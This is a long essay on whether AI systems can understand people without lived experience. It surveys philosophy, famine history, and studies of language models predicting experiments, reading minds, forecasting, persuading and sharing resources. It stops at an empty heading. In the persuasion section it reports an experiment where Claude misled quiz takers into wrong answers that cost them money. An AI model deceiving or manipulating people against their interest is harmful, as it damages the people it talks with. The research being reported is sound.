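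Weber also saw that empathy can go wrong. People hide their real motives, sometimes from themselves, and two actions that look alike can have opposite motives. Someone may be torn between two impulses, and only what they finally do shows which was stronger. He therefore treated even the most convincing interpretation as a hypothesis. A good explanation had to make sense as something a person would do, and evidence had to show that people do act that way. His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people will spend the poorer coin and keep the better one. That makes sense, and records of good coins disappearing from circulation confirm it.

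By this standard, an explanation needs both an intelligible motive and a check against the evidence. A machine that found a correlation but could give no motive for it would not have explained anything, and neither would a sensitive biographer who never checked a guess against the documents. But an investigator can meet both requirements without having had the motive.

### Using yourself as a model

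Psychologists have a version of this dispute about how people work out what others think and feel in everyday life. In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a story about two men who reach the airport half an hour late for different flights. The first man's flight left on time, while the second man's was delayed and left five minutes ago. When asked which man was more upset, 96 per cent of people chose the second.

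According to *theory theory*, people judge how annoyed a traveller would be at missing a flight by applying general beliefs about minds, such as that near misses are more frustrating. According to *simulation theory*, they imagine missing the flight themselves, notice how annoyed they would be, and attribute that reaction to the traveller. Some simulation theorists cite mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when we do something and when we watch someone else do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that critics doubt this interpretation because the activity may depend on having already understood what the other person is doing. People probably use both methods. Simulation theorists also distinguish recognising a frightened face from working out why someone resigned.

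A machine with no feelings could not simulate in this sense because it would have no annoyance of its own to draw on, but it could still use a theory. People have written about near misses so often that a language model can learn how travellers react to them without ever having travelled.

People's current state can distort their simulation of others, which bears on the second premise. In 2003 the psychologists Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost in the woods without food or water. People who had just exercised were more likely than those about to exercise to think that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger. Everyone in the study had been thirsty before, but their answers were affected by whether they were thirsty at that moment. Having once had a motive therefore does not guarantee a good grasp of it later. For example, a well-fed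 official who went hungry as a child may still misjudge the hungry.

Sometimes simulation fails completely, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of school shooters. Even after reading a killer's manifesto, most of us cannot see how the motives in it could be reasons for killing, so we fall back on general knowledge, such as that some people who do this are isolated or depressed. In such cases a human expert has to rely on this kind of knowledge, as a machine would.

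### What people see from where they stand

Another defence of lived experience rests more on a person's position in society than on their feelings. Standpoint theory holds that some social facts are easier to see from the position of the people they disadvantage. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock developed it in 1983 from Karl Marx's idea that factory workers could see workings of the economy that owners had no need to see. She argued that women's work, especially housework and raising children, gives a similar view of how a society keeps itself going. For example, a live-in maid has to learn her employers' habits, moods and vanities to keep her job, but they may not know her children's names.

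Blind people had the same kind of advantage over sighted people in the imitation games. The maid and the blind person understand the other group because they have had to pay attention to people who did not have to pay attention to them, not because they have a special faculty.

Standpoint theorists do not claim that hardship automatically brings insight. Hartsock thought a group had to achieve its standpoint through shared struggle and analysis. The life of the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng shows why. In 1959, when Yang was a student, his adoptive father starved to death in a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Yang grieved, but he took the death for a private misfortune and did not blame the government. He understood what had happened only decades later, after using his access as a reporter to search official archives across the country.

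Drawing on standpoint theory, the philosopher Sandra Harding argued that researchers should begin their questions from the lives of people at the bottom of society, because the questions that occur to people at the top leave too much out. She thought outsiders could do this, and that men could learn to start from women's lives. If so, a machine might be able to do it too. But it might not do so by default, because a language model learns mostly from people who had the education and leisure to write, and the people who build it and pay for it decide what it works on.

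The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues that having a first child teaches you something you could not have learned any other way, and may also change what you care about. Paul concludes that people without children cannot rationally choose whether to have a child by imagining what parenthood would be like for them. Surveys of parents don't solve the problem, because they describe parents in general rather than the parent you would become.

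Paul's argument is about choosing your own life. A sociologist who wants to explain why new parents move closer to the grandparents is not making that choice, and surveys are the right evidence for this purpose. The argument also applies to every human expert, because although an AI may lack every human experience, each person lacks nearly all of them. Many obstetricians have never given birth, and few diplomats have been refugees. But people can try to imagine an experience they haven't had by combining and enlarging memories of others. Someone who has never been to war can draw on memories of being frightened, tired and far from home, which a system that has felt nothing would lack.

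### What testimony carries

People can learn about an experience they have not had by listening to those who have. This is one reason people film Holocaust survivors, and philosophers such as Cath treat good testimony as the best substitute for first-hand experience. Adults born blind learn how colour works in much the same way. A language model has access to far more testimony than any person could read.

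The reply is that much is never recorded, and that the gaps are not random. People cannot write about the experiences that killed them. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, wrote that survivors like himself were not the true witnesses, because those who had suffered the worst had not come back. People who cannot write depend on someone to interview them, and they answer the questions the interviewer thought to ask. They keep quiet about what shames them and leave out what seems too ordinary to mention. More reading would not fill these gaps, because adding accounts does not help when all of them omit the same thing.

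This seriously limits what a machine can learn from texts. The limit lies in the records, so a historian who was not there faces it too. Only the survivor has another source, her own memory, and it covers only the part she lived through.

### A famine, a historian and a machine

The British researcher Alex de Waal interviewed and surveyed people who had lived through the famine of 1984–85 in Darfur, in western Sudan. He found that many families had chosen to go hungry, although aid agencies assumed that starving people want food above all. These families ate wild plants, kept their seed for planting, and held on to animals they could have sold for grain. Their main fear was losing their farms and herds, and with them their way of life.

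Imagine a woman who survived a famine, a historian of famine who has never missed a meal, and an AI system that has read every recorded testimony.

| Question | Survivor | Historian | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the hunger like? | Knows | Knows a little, from testimony and much milder hunger | Can describe it, but does not know it if it has no experience |
| Why did her family keep its seed? | Can explain | Can explain after asking her | Can explain if somebody recorded her reasons |
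| Why did more people die in some places than in others? | Has seen only a few places | Can explain with a survey | Needs the survey as well as the testimonies |
| Why did help come late? | Can usually only guess | Can explain with official records | Needs the official records too |

The seed is the best test of the argument from lived experience, because keeping it makes no sense to someone who sees only that the family was starving. The survivor can explain the decision at once, but she can also give other people her reasons: without seed there would be no harvest, and without a harvest the family would have had to leave for good. Neither the historian nor the machine needs to have been hungry to follow this. But before anyone asked, both would probably have made the agencies' mistake. This is Harding's point, and it concerns where an inquiry starts more than what the investigator has felt.

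The survivor has no such advantage in explaining the deaths. De Waal estimated that the famine killed about 100,000 people, most of them through diseases such as measles and diarrhoea. Richer households lost about as many members as poorer ones, and the death rate depended much more on how crowded a place was and whether it had clean water. No one could have seen this pattern from inside one household. A woman who lost two children might well have said they died because the family ran out of food, and she might have been wrong.

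Someone who has lived through a famine knows more about how hunger affects judgement than a historian or a machine that has only studied it, but researchers have recorded some of what hunger does. In 1944 and 1945, researchers at the University of Minnesota half-starved 36 volunteers for 24 weeks, until they had lost about a quarter of their weight. The men became listless and irritable and thought constantly about food, and some began to collect recipes. A historian or a machine can use these findings to explain why hungry people quarrel or stop making plans. The study didn't reproduce all of what people face in a famine, because the volunteers knew when their hunger would end and none of them had to decide which child to feed.

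A survivor may never have told anyone about a decision like that. If it is the reason she later left the village, the historian and the system will both get the reason wrong, and only she could correct them. The historian might win her trust over several visits. A machine could interview her too, and it is hard to say which of them she would tell more. She might refuse to discuss the decision with something that has never been hungry or had a child, or she might find it easier to tell a listener that doesn't know her neighbours.

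## How well AI predicts and reads people

Understanding people can mean predicting what they will do, explaining why they did it, or knowing what their lives feel like. Researchers have tested prediction the most. Anyone can check a prediction, but it is hard to judge an explanation of, for example, why a woman left her village. If a system that has never lived a human life predicts people as well as human experts do, lived experience is not necessary for prediction.

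### Predicting the results of experiments

In a typical social science experiment, one group of people reads a message, another does not, and the difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a varied set of imaginary Americans, then averaged the answers. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as strongly as human forecasters' predictions did.

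GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the results of experiments that were still unpublished when its training ended, so the presence of published results in its training data cannot explain its success. It ranked the effects more accurately than it estimated their sizes, which it exaggerated.

Results are weaker outside surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a system on 276 experiments from the economics literature that measured what people did in ordinary life. The system predicted the outcomes with 78 per cent accuracy, but was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. People who think lived experience helps in predicting behaviour would expect it to do worse on those subjects. The experiments came from well-known publications, so the system may have memorised some of the results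 from its training data.

Training a model on more data about human behaviour improves its predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a small model on the individual answers of 400,491 people in 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, 2025). On studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the spread of human answers 26 per cent better than before the training, and 13 per cent better than predictions from GPT-4o, a much larger model.

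### Centaur and its critics

The most ambitious project of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; revised version in *Nature*, 2025) presented as a model of human cognition in general. They further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, such as gambling and memory tasks. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than nearly all of the specialised mathematical models that psychologists had already built for many of these tasks.

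Critics accept most of the predictions but reject the conclusion that Centaur models the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't can produce the same outputs, so comparing outputs cannot tell them apart.

Other critics changed the tasks. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a test of short-term memory and found that it could repeat 256 digits, while people can repeat about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give one particular answer. A person would obey, but Centaur often kept choosing what participants in the original experiment had chosen. It had apparently learned which answers tend to follow which patterns of text, and this stopped working when the instructions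 changed.

These tests weaken the claim about cognition, but they weaken the case for using Centaur to make forecasts within the range of its training less. They also provide little evidence about larger models, which follow unusual instructions much better.

### Why one person is harder to predict than a thousand

Suppose a leaflet raises average support for a policy from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale, and individual answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points both among people who read it and among people who didn't. With 1,000 people in each group, individual differences nearly cancel out, and the measured effect will usually be within about two points of the true 5. A forecaster who predicts an effect of 5 will look very accurate. But if the same forecaster predicts a score of 55 for each person who read the leaflet, the average miss will be about 20 points.

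To do better, the forecaster has to know how readers differ. Predictions that correlate with people's answers at *r* can shrink the spread of the errors to √(1 − *r*²) times its original size. A correlation of 0.6 would reduce it from 25 points to 20, and a correlation of 0.2 only to 24.5.

The second figure is close to what researchers have found for "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person using information about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and compared each person's answers with the twin's. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 scores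 0.83.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model's accuracy of 75 per cent is only 12 points higher than random answers would get. Nearly all of that improvement comes from its general knowledge of how people answer. The 500 answers add almost nothing to the accuracy that 14 facts provide, and they raise the correlation only slightly.

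The twins' averages were also off, by about a third of a standard deviation. The average answer of eight or ten people picked at random would be about as accurate. This is consistent with Hewitt's results, because a treatment effect is a difference between two averages. A model that rates both groups too high by the same amount still gets the effect right.

### A thousand interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a better-known project, reached a more positive result. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, starting with their life stories. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their answers were. The first version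 of the project used 2024 models, and the latest uses Claude Opus 5.5.

People who answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5 per cent of the time. Always picking the most common answer would be right 59.3 per cent of the time. A simulation given only demographic facts about a person was right 60.4 per cent of the time, while one given the person's interview and other survey answers was right 72.8 per cent of the time. The second simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation and people's own consistency.

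Several differences could explain why these simulations did so much better than the twins. The model is newer. The interviews cover much of the same ground as the survey and directly contain the answer to about one in ten scored questions, whereas Peng and colleagues tested their twins on unfamiliar tasks.

Two-hour interviews about people's lives did not help the model predict their choices in economic games, such as how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. With choices put on a scale from 0 to 1, the most detailed simulation was off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. When people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how those values hold up when money or reputation is involved.

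None of this shows that a person who read the same interview would do better, because the benchmark is the participant's own second answer, not a guess by a psychologist or friend. People who talk with someone for two hours may be just as bad at predicting what that person will do with money.

### How the simulated people differ from real ones

Simulated people are too much alike. In Park's study, simulations given only demographic facts had 70 per cent of the spread of the real answers, and interviews and surveys raised this to 87 per cent. Simulated people's attitudes also follow their politics too closely. Attitudes correlated with political ideology at an average of 0.26 among real participants and 0.57 among the demographic simulations. A simulated conservative is therefore less likely than a real one to depart from the usual conservative views, for example by favouring stricter pollution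 rules because of a river near home.

The simulations also overestimated the effects of the five experiments, by a median factor of 8.2 when they used demographics alone and 4.9 when they used interviews and surveys. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a study around an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people required.

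In the games, the simulated players stayed closer than real players to the choices that earn the most money. Peng and colleagues found the same "hyper-rationality" in their digital twins. More information about the person did not reduce it.

AI predicts some groups less accurately than others. In Park's study, the accuracy of the demographic simulations differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education. Using interviews and surveys reduced the gap to 2.7 points, slightly less than the gap in people's own consistency. But everyone in the study was an English-speaking American. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that the further a country is from the United States culturally, the less the answers of OpenAI's models resembled those of its people. Better interviews can correct a model's predictions only for the people who are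 interviewed.

### Tests of reading feelings and beliefs

In tests of emotional intelligence, test-takers judge what someone in a story feels or choose the best way to respond. One item might describe an employee whose colleague is taking credit for his idea, and offer four possible reactions. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave five such tests to six language models, which averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in earlier studies. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the tests, and 467 people who took both versions found them about equally difficult.

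These models were better than ordinary people at recognising the recommended answer. But experts wrote the answer key, so the tests cannot show that a model is better than the experts. The tests also measure whether someone knows what to do in a four-sentence story, which is a different skill from doing it with an angry colleague in the room.

Psychologists test the ability to infer beliefs with stories in which a character is mistaken. In one, Anna puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and someone moves it to a cupboard. Most children under four say Anna will look in the cupboard. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 1,907 people on these and related tests, including tests of irony, hints and misdirection. GPT-4 matched or beat people on every test except recognising a faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that it could infer that a speaker had not known a remark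 would hurt, but tended not to give a definite answer.

The classic stories appear in thousands of textbooks, so a model might give the familiar answer without following what the character can see. Tomer Ullman (2023) changed small details, such as making a container transparent so the character could see inside, and GPT-3.5 often still gave the answer to the original story.

*SimpleToM*, by Yuling Gu and colleagues (2024), tested whether models could use what a character knows to predict and judge that character's behaviour. In one story, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside. GPT-4o correctly identified whether characters in such stories were aware of the problem more than 95 per cent of the time. But it correctly predicted what they would do next, such as pay for the can or report the mould, only about half the time, and correctly judged whether their behaviour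 was reasonable about 15 per cent of the time. It could state what the shopper did not know, but failed to use this unless asked about it. Models showed the same weakness when they had to list what came to mind about abstract words.

These results are all for models from 2023 to 2025. Models that reason before answering already did much better on *SimpleToM*, and current ones may well solve all of it.

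### Replies to people in distress

In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that doctors had already answered, unpaid, on a public internet forum. Health professionals who did not know the source of each reply rated 45 per cent of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5 per cent of the doctors'. The comparison overstates ChatGPT's advantage, since the doctors were volunteers and wrote about 50 words per reply, while ChatGPT wrote about 200.

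Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) used a stronger comparison group that included trained crisis line responders. Across four experiments, 556 outside readers still rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than the human ones, even when they knew which were which.

People respond differently to a reply when they believe an AI wrote it. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that people who described a difficult situation felt more heard after reading an AI's reply than a human's, but less heard when they believed the reply came from an AI. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this belief in nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants who were told that a person had written theirs rated them as more empathic and supportive than the others did. The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. People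 who wanted emotional contact also tended to choose a human, even if they had to wait.

An AI wrote the words in both cases, so the lower ratings cannot reflect a failure of understanding by the machine. The participants valued something besides the words, presumably that another person had felt for them or given up time for them. A machine could not fill this part of a counsellor's role by understanding people better, because it depends on being human. AI already equals or exceeds trained people at finding the right words in short written exchanges, but these studies do not test whether it could support the same person through a year of illness.

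### Forecasting world events

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people in many fields already perform close to the limit that chance imposes. They predicted that in two of these fields, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interest, AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans".

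At that time AI was clearly behind at forecasting. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. On 200 of these questions, expert forecasters beat the best model by a margin that chance could not plausibly explain. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, about a year later, the best model had an error score of 0.101, and superforecasters had 0.081. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Always saying 50 per cent would score 0.25. (The tournament scores that Sotala cites use a scale twice as large.)

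In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with a program that searches for news.

The objections to this result are serious:

- The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and a statistical adjustment makes up for the different questions. The institute admits that this grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from the firm that employs many superforecasters, calls this racing against people who left the track two years ago.
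- On questions taken from betting markets, forecasters can see the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 forecasters had done worse than that price and that none had reliably beaten it. Anyone who merely copied the price would have ranked with the best, so a tie on these questions reveals little about skill.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the first problem by having people and AI systems answer new questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On a scale where 0 is a tie, the bots' score relative to the professionals was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

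Opinions of AI forecasting have risen as its scores have improved. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew a judgement made a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, though de Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers the best AI systems equal or superior to top human forecasters on standard questions, but thinks it is still uncertain how well they do on other kinds, such as how one event would change the chances of another.

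The prediction about forecasting still stands as worded, because AI has caught up with trained people but not meaningfully outperformed them. The reasoning behind it is harder to assess. If every question concerned an event with a true probability of 90 per cent, even a perfect forecaster would score 0.09, so the superforecasters' 0.081 could be near the limit. But nobody knows how much of the uncertainty in world events is due to chance. A system that closed a gap of 20 points in about a year might stop at the human level because there is nothing more to know, or it might keep improving. In an earlier essay, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander expected the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

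If AI does level off at forecasting, this would support Narayanan and Kapoor on forecasting but not on much else, because chance may limit how well anyone can predict an election without limiting how well a machine can design a drug. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* similarly argues that Alexander gives their general view too much credit in that case.

### Persuasion

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the persuasion half of the prediction is already failing. Its main evidence is a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. But the human debaters were ordinary participants,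 not the trained debaters the prediction is about.

Larger trials have measured political persuasion. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe a trial in *Nature* with more than 2,000 Americans, in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Adapting the message to the individual made little difference. The models that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive, but they also tended to be less accurate. This suggests that the models persuaded people by producing more arguments than a person could in the same time, rather than by reading them unusually well.

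But changing one's mind about a candidate isn't acting against one's own interest. An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) comes closer. People took a quiz that paid for correct answers while a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a cash incentive, tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. Claude was more successful in both directions, and the people it misled earned less. This is the best evidence against the prediction, and it dates from only a month later. But the quiz takers did not know they were acting against their interest, the stakes were small, and the human persuaders were untrained. A decisive test would compare AI with experienced salespeople or negotiators, but it would be hard to design ethically.

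### What accurate prediction shows about understanding

In Park's study, a conventional statistical program also predicted the survey answers. It used demographic facts and other survey answers, and had learned from other participants how these go together. It was right 72.6 per cent of the time, against 72.8 for Claude Opus 5.5 with both the interviews and the other survey answers. Nobody would say that the program understands the participants, so this level of accuracy alone cannot show that Claude does. (Claude had the harder task, because it had not seen how anyone else in the study answered the questions.)

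A change in circumstances shows whether a predictor has also found an explanation. Suppose two people forecast attendance at a village clinic. One has noticed that few patients come on wet Tuesdays. The other also knows that this is because no bus runs on Tuesdays and people will not walk in the rain. Their forecasts are equally good until the council adds a Tuesday bus, when only the second knows to expect more patients.

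By this standard, predicting experiments is more impressive than predicting survey answers, because an experiment deliberately changes something. GPT-4's success in predicting unpublished experiments is evidence that it had learned something about what causes groups of people to change their minds, at least for Americans answering surveys. Centaur's failure to respond to new instructions is evidence that it had not learned what causes people's behavior. The results from the economic games fall in between, since the model's predictions reflected the incentives but overestimated how closely people would follow them.

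Even perfect predictions would not show that a machine knows what fear or generosity feels like. Researchers could test whether lived experience helps people predict others by interviewing expectant parents about their plans, then giving the interviews to people with children, people without children, and an AI. Each would predict what the expectant parents will do in their first year with the baby. If lived experience helps, the people with children should predict more accurately than the people without, and the AI's accuracy would show whether learning from text can make up for not having that experience.

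## Why people produce social and environmental failures

A social or environmental failure here means an outcome that few people want but many help to cause, such as smog or overfishing. This excludes massacres, which somebody wants, and earthquakes, which nobody causes. Predicting what each person will do does not by itself explain a depleted fishery, because perhaps none of the people who fished there wanted to deplete it.

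In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling described a model in which two kinds of pieces share a board, and a piece moves whenever fewer than about a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Large blocks of a single kind soon form, even though every piece would have stayed in a mixed neighbourhood. A city could divide itself in the same way without any resident wanting it to. In American cities, lenders and officials also deliberately kept Black families out of white areas for decades. Understanding such an outcome requires knowing how people's choices combine as well as why each person made them.

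Four common explanations of social and environmental failures are incentives, scattered knowledge, poor judgement, and the power of people who benefit from the status quo. Anyone who thinks an AI could not understand these failures without living a human life has to say which of these explanations can't be understood without that experience.

### Ten herders and a pasture

The best-known account of incentives is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which uses the example of a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herders share it. An extra cow is worth 1 to its owner, but it eats grass worth 1.5 to the group, a loss the ten share equally at 0.15 each. A herder who adds a cow gains 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. But if all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 0.15 for each of the ten cows, a net loss of 0.5.

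| Herders who add a cow | Result for each who adds | Result for each who doesn't | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.85 | −0.15 | −0.5 |
| 6 | +0.10 | −0.90 | −3.0 |
| 7 | −0.05 | −1.05 | −3.5 |
| 10 | −0.50 | – | −5.0 |

A herder is 0.85 better off adding the extra cow, whatever the others do. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If six or fewer herders add a cow, those who do still come out ahead, so they may notice nothing wrong until a seventh joins in.

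Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" explains overgrazing by comparing what a herder gains and loses by adding an animal to a shared pasture. The herder gets all the proceeds from the animal, but the damage from overgrazing is spread among all the herders, so each has a reason to keep adding animals. A herder would also know what it is like to watch a neighbour's cattle eat the last good grass, but Hardin did not need that experience to find the explanation.

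Hardin was wrong, however, to expect shared resources to end in ruin unless a government controlled them or someone owned them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected studies of communities that had managed shared resources for themselves, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for the fishing spots each September and then moved along by one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones.

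In communities that succeeded, the users usually made the rules themselves, watched one another, and began with small penalties. Small penalties may be enough when offenders are likely to be caught. In the herders' example, a fine deters the extra cow if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds 0.85. The fine must therefore exceed 4.25 if an inspector catches one offender in five, but only about 1.06 if neighbours catch four in five.

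Ostrom also described communities that failed, including Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where the users never agreed on workable rules. Hardin later conceded that "The Tragedy of the Commons" should have been about *unmanaged* commons.

The fishers' experience mattered a great deal to the design of Alanya's rules, because they knew where the fish went in each season. But Ostrom could explain why the rules worked by comparing reports from many places, most of them written by other researchers. Ostrom had evidence that Hardin lacked, and a machine could use that evidence too.

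### What a planner cannot collect

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. A shipping agent knows which boat is leaving half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. Hayek thought prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though few know why. A planner who replaces prices with orders loses this information and may create a shortage no one intended.

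The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott applied a similar idea to state projects in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Between 1973 and 1976, Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often by force. Officials put many villages beside roads, where the state could reach them easily, but some were far from good soil. Farmers could no longer use what they knew about their old fields, such as which corner flooded and which crop survived a late rain. Harvests fell, though drought was partly to blame, and the country had to import food.

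Of the four explanations, scattered knowledge seems to favour lived experience the most. But the experience that matters is of a particular plot of land, and an expert from the capital lacks it as much as a machine does. A machine could even have an advantage, because it could interview all five million farmers before anyone moved. However, farmers might not think to mention the corner that floods, and anyone who expects the plan to depend on the answers has a reason to distort them. If ten villages each ask for twice the water they need, their requests will mislead a superintelligence unless it can check them.

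Local experience can also miss a failure that develops slowly. Scott describes how German foresters replaced mixed woods with rows of Norway spruce. The first crop did very well because it was living off soil the old forest had built up. A spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so the decline showed only in the second crop, about a century after the first planting. No forester lived through both crops, so people could find the pattern only in records.

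### Running a simulated town

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied poor judgement by putting 48 people in charge of Lohhausen, a small virtual town. Each ran it for ten simulated years, with power over taxes, housing and the watch factory that employed much of the town. They could ask for any information they wanted.

This design rules out most other explanations. No rival could exploit the town, nobody could block a decision, and participants could get the facts by asking. Many still did badly. They worked on one problem at a time, reacted to current conditions instead of to how they were changing, and overlooked side effects. In a related simulation of a farming region in Africa, many participants improved medical care and the food supply. The population then outgrew the food supply, and a famine followed that they had not expected.

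All the participants had spent their lives in towns or villages, but this did not prepare them to govern one. The successful participants asked "why" more often and tested their guesses instead of treating them as facts. In the original study, intelligence test scores did not predict success, although later research with similar simulations found a moderate connection.

A machine should do well here because it can simulate a policy thousands of times before anyone adopts it, but this helps only if the simulation resembles the real town. A model that left out the soil would not have shown the foresters the problem with spruce.

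### A city without clean water

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, describes a presentation by an engineer from a leading AI company. The engineer suggested that advanced AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like, and lists those who stand in its way:

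- Residents do not want higher bills.
- Unionised workers at the water authority do not want machines to replace them.
- Shopkeepers do not want crews to dig up the street.
- The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes.
- Armed "water mafias" buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices.

Most of these people would like the city to have clean water, and each has an understandable reason to resist this way of getting it. The water sellers are different because they profit from the shortage. Their power is also a different obstacle from the incentives in the herders' example. All ten herders lose and would gain from an agreement, but a water seller would lose from any agreement that worked.

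As standpoint theory would predict, a resident may know which official takes the sellers' money and what happened to the last person who complained. People rarely write such things down, so a system that had read every report on the city could miss them. But the same resident may not know why the minister refused the loan, so a good investigator has to talk to both the resident and the minister. Fukuyama could describe the whole arrangement without having queued for water himself.

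### AI agents with a lake to share

If hunger, pride or fear caused these failures, one would not expect them in groups of AI agents. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested such groups in GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for 12 months. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons each.

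Suppose each agent instead takes 12 tons a month, two more than the lake can sustain. The first month's catch of 60 tons leaves 40, which doubles to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which doubles to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons but only 40 exist, so they empty the lake.

Most of the 15 models never kept the resource going for the full year. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.3 per cent of runs. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and they did better still when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Adding a greedy newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents cut the group's survival rate to 33.3 per cent. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of greed, which resembles what Dörner saw in people.

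Those models are now more than two years old, and better reasoning may have fixed some of this. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation. GovSim also gives every agent the same rights, so it does not test explanations based on power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces a version in which one agent may take everything left in the pool.

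### One agent for each person

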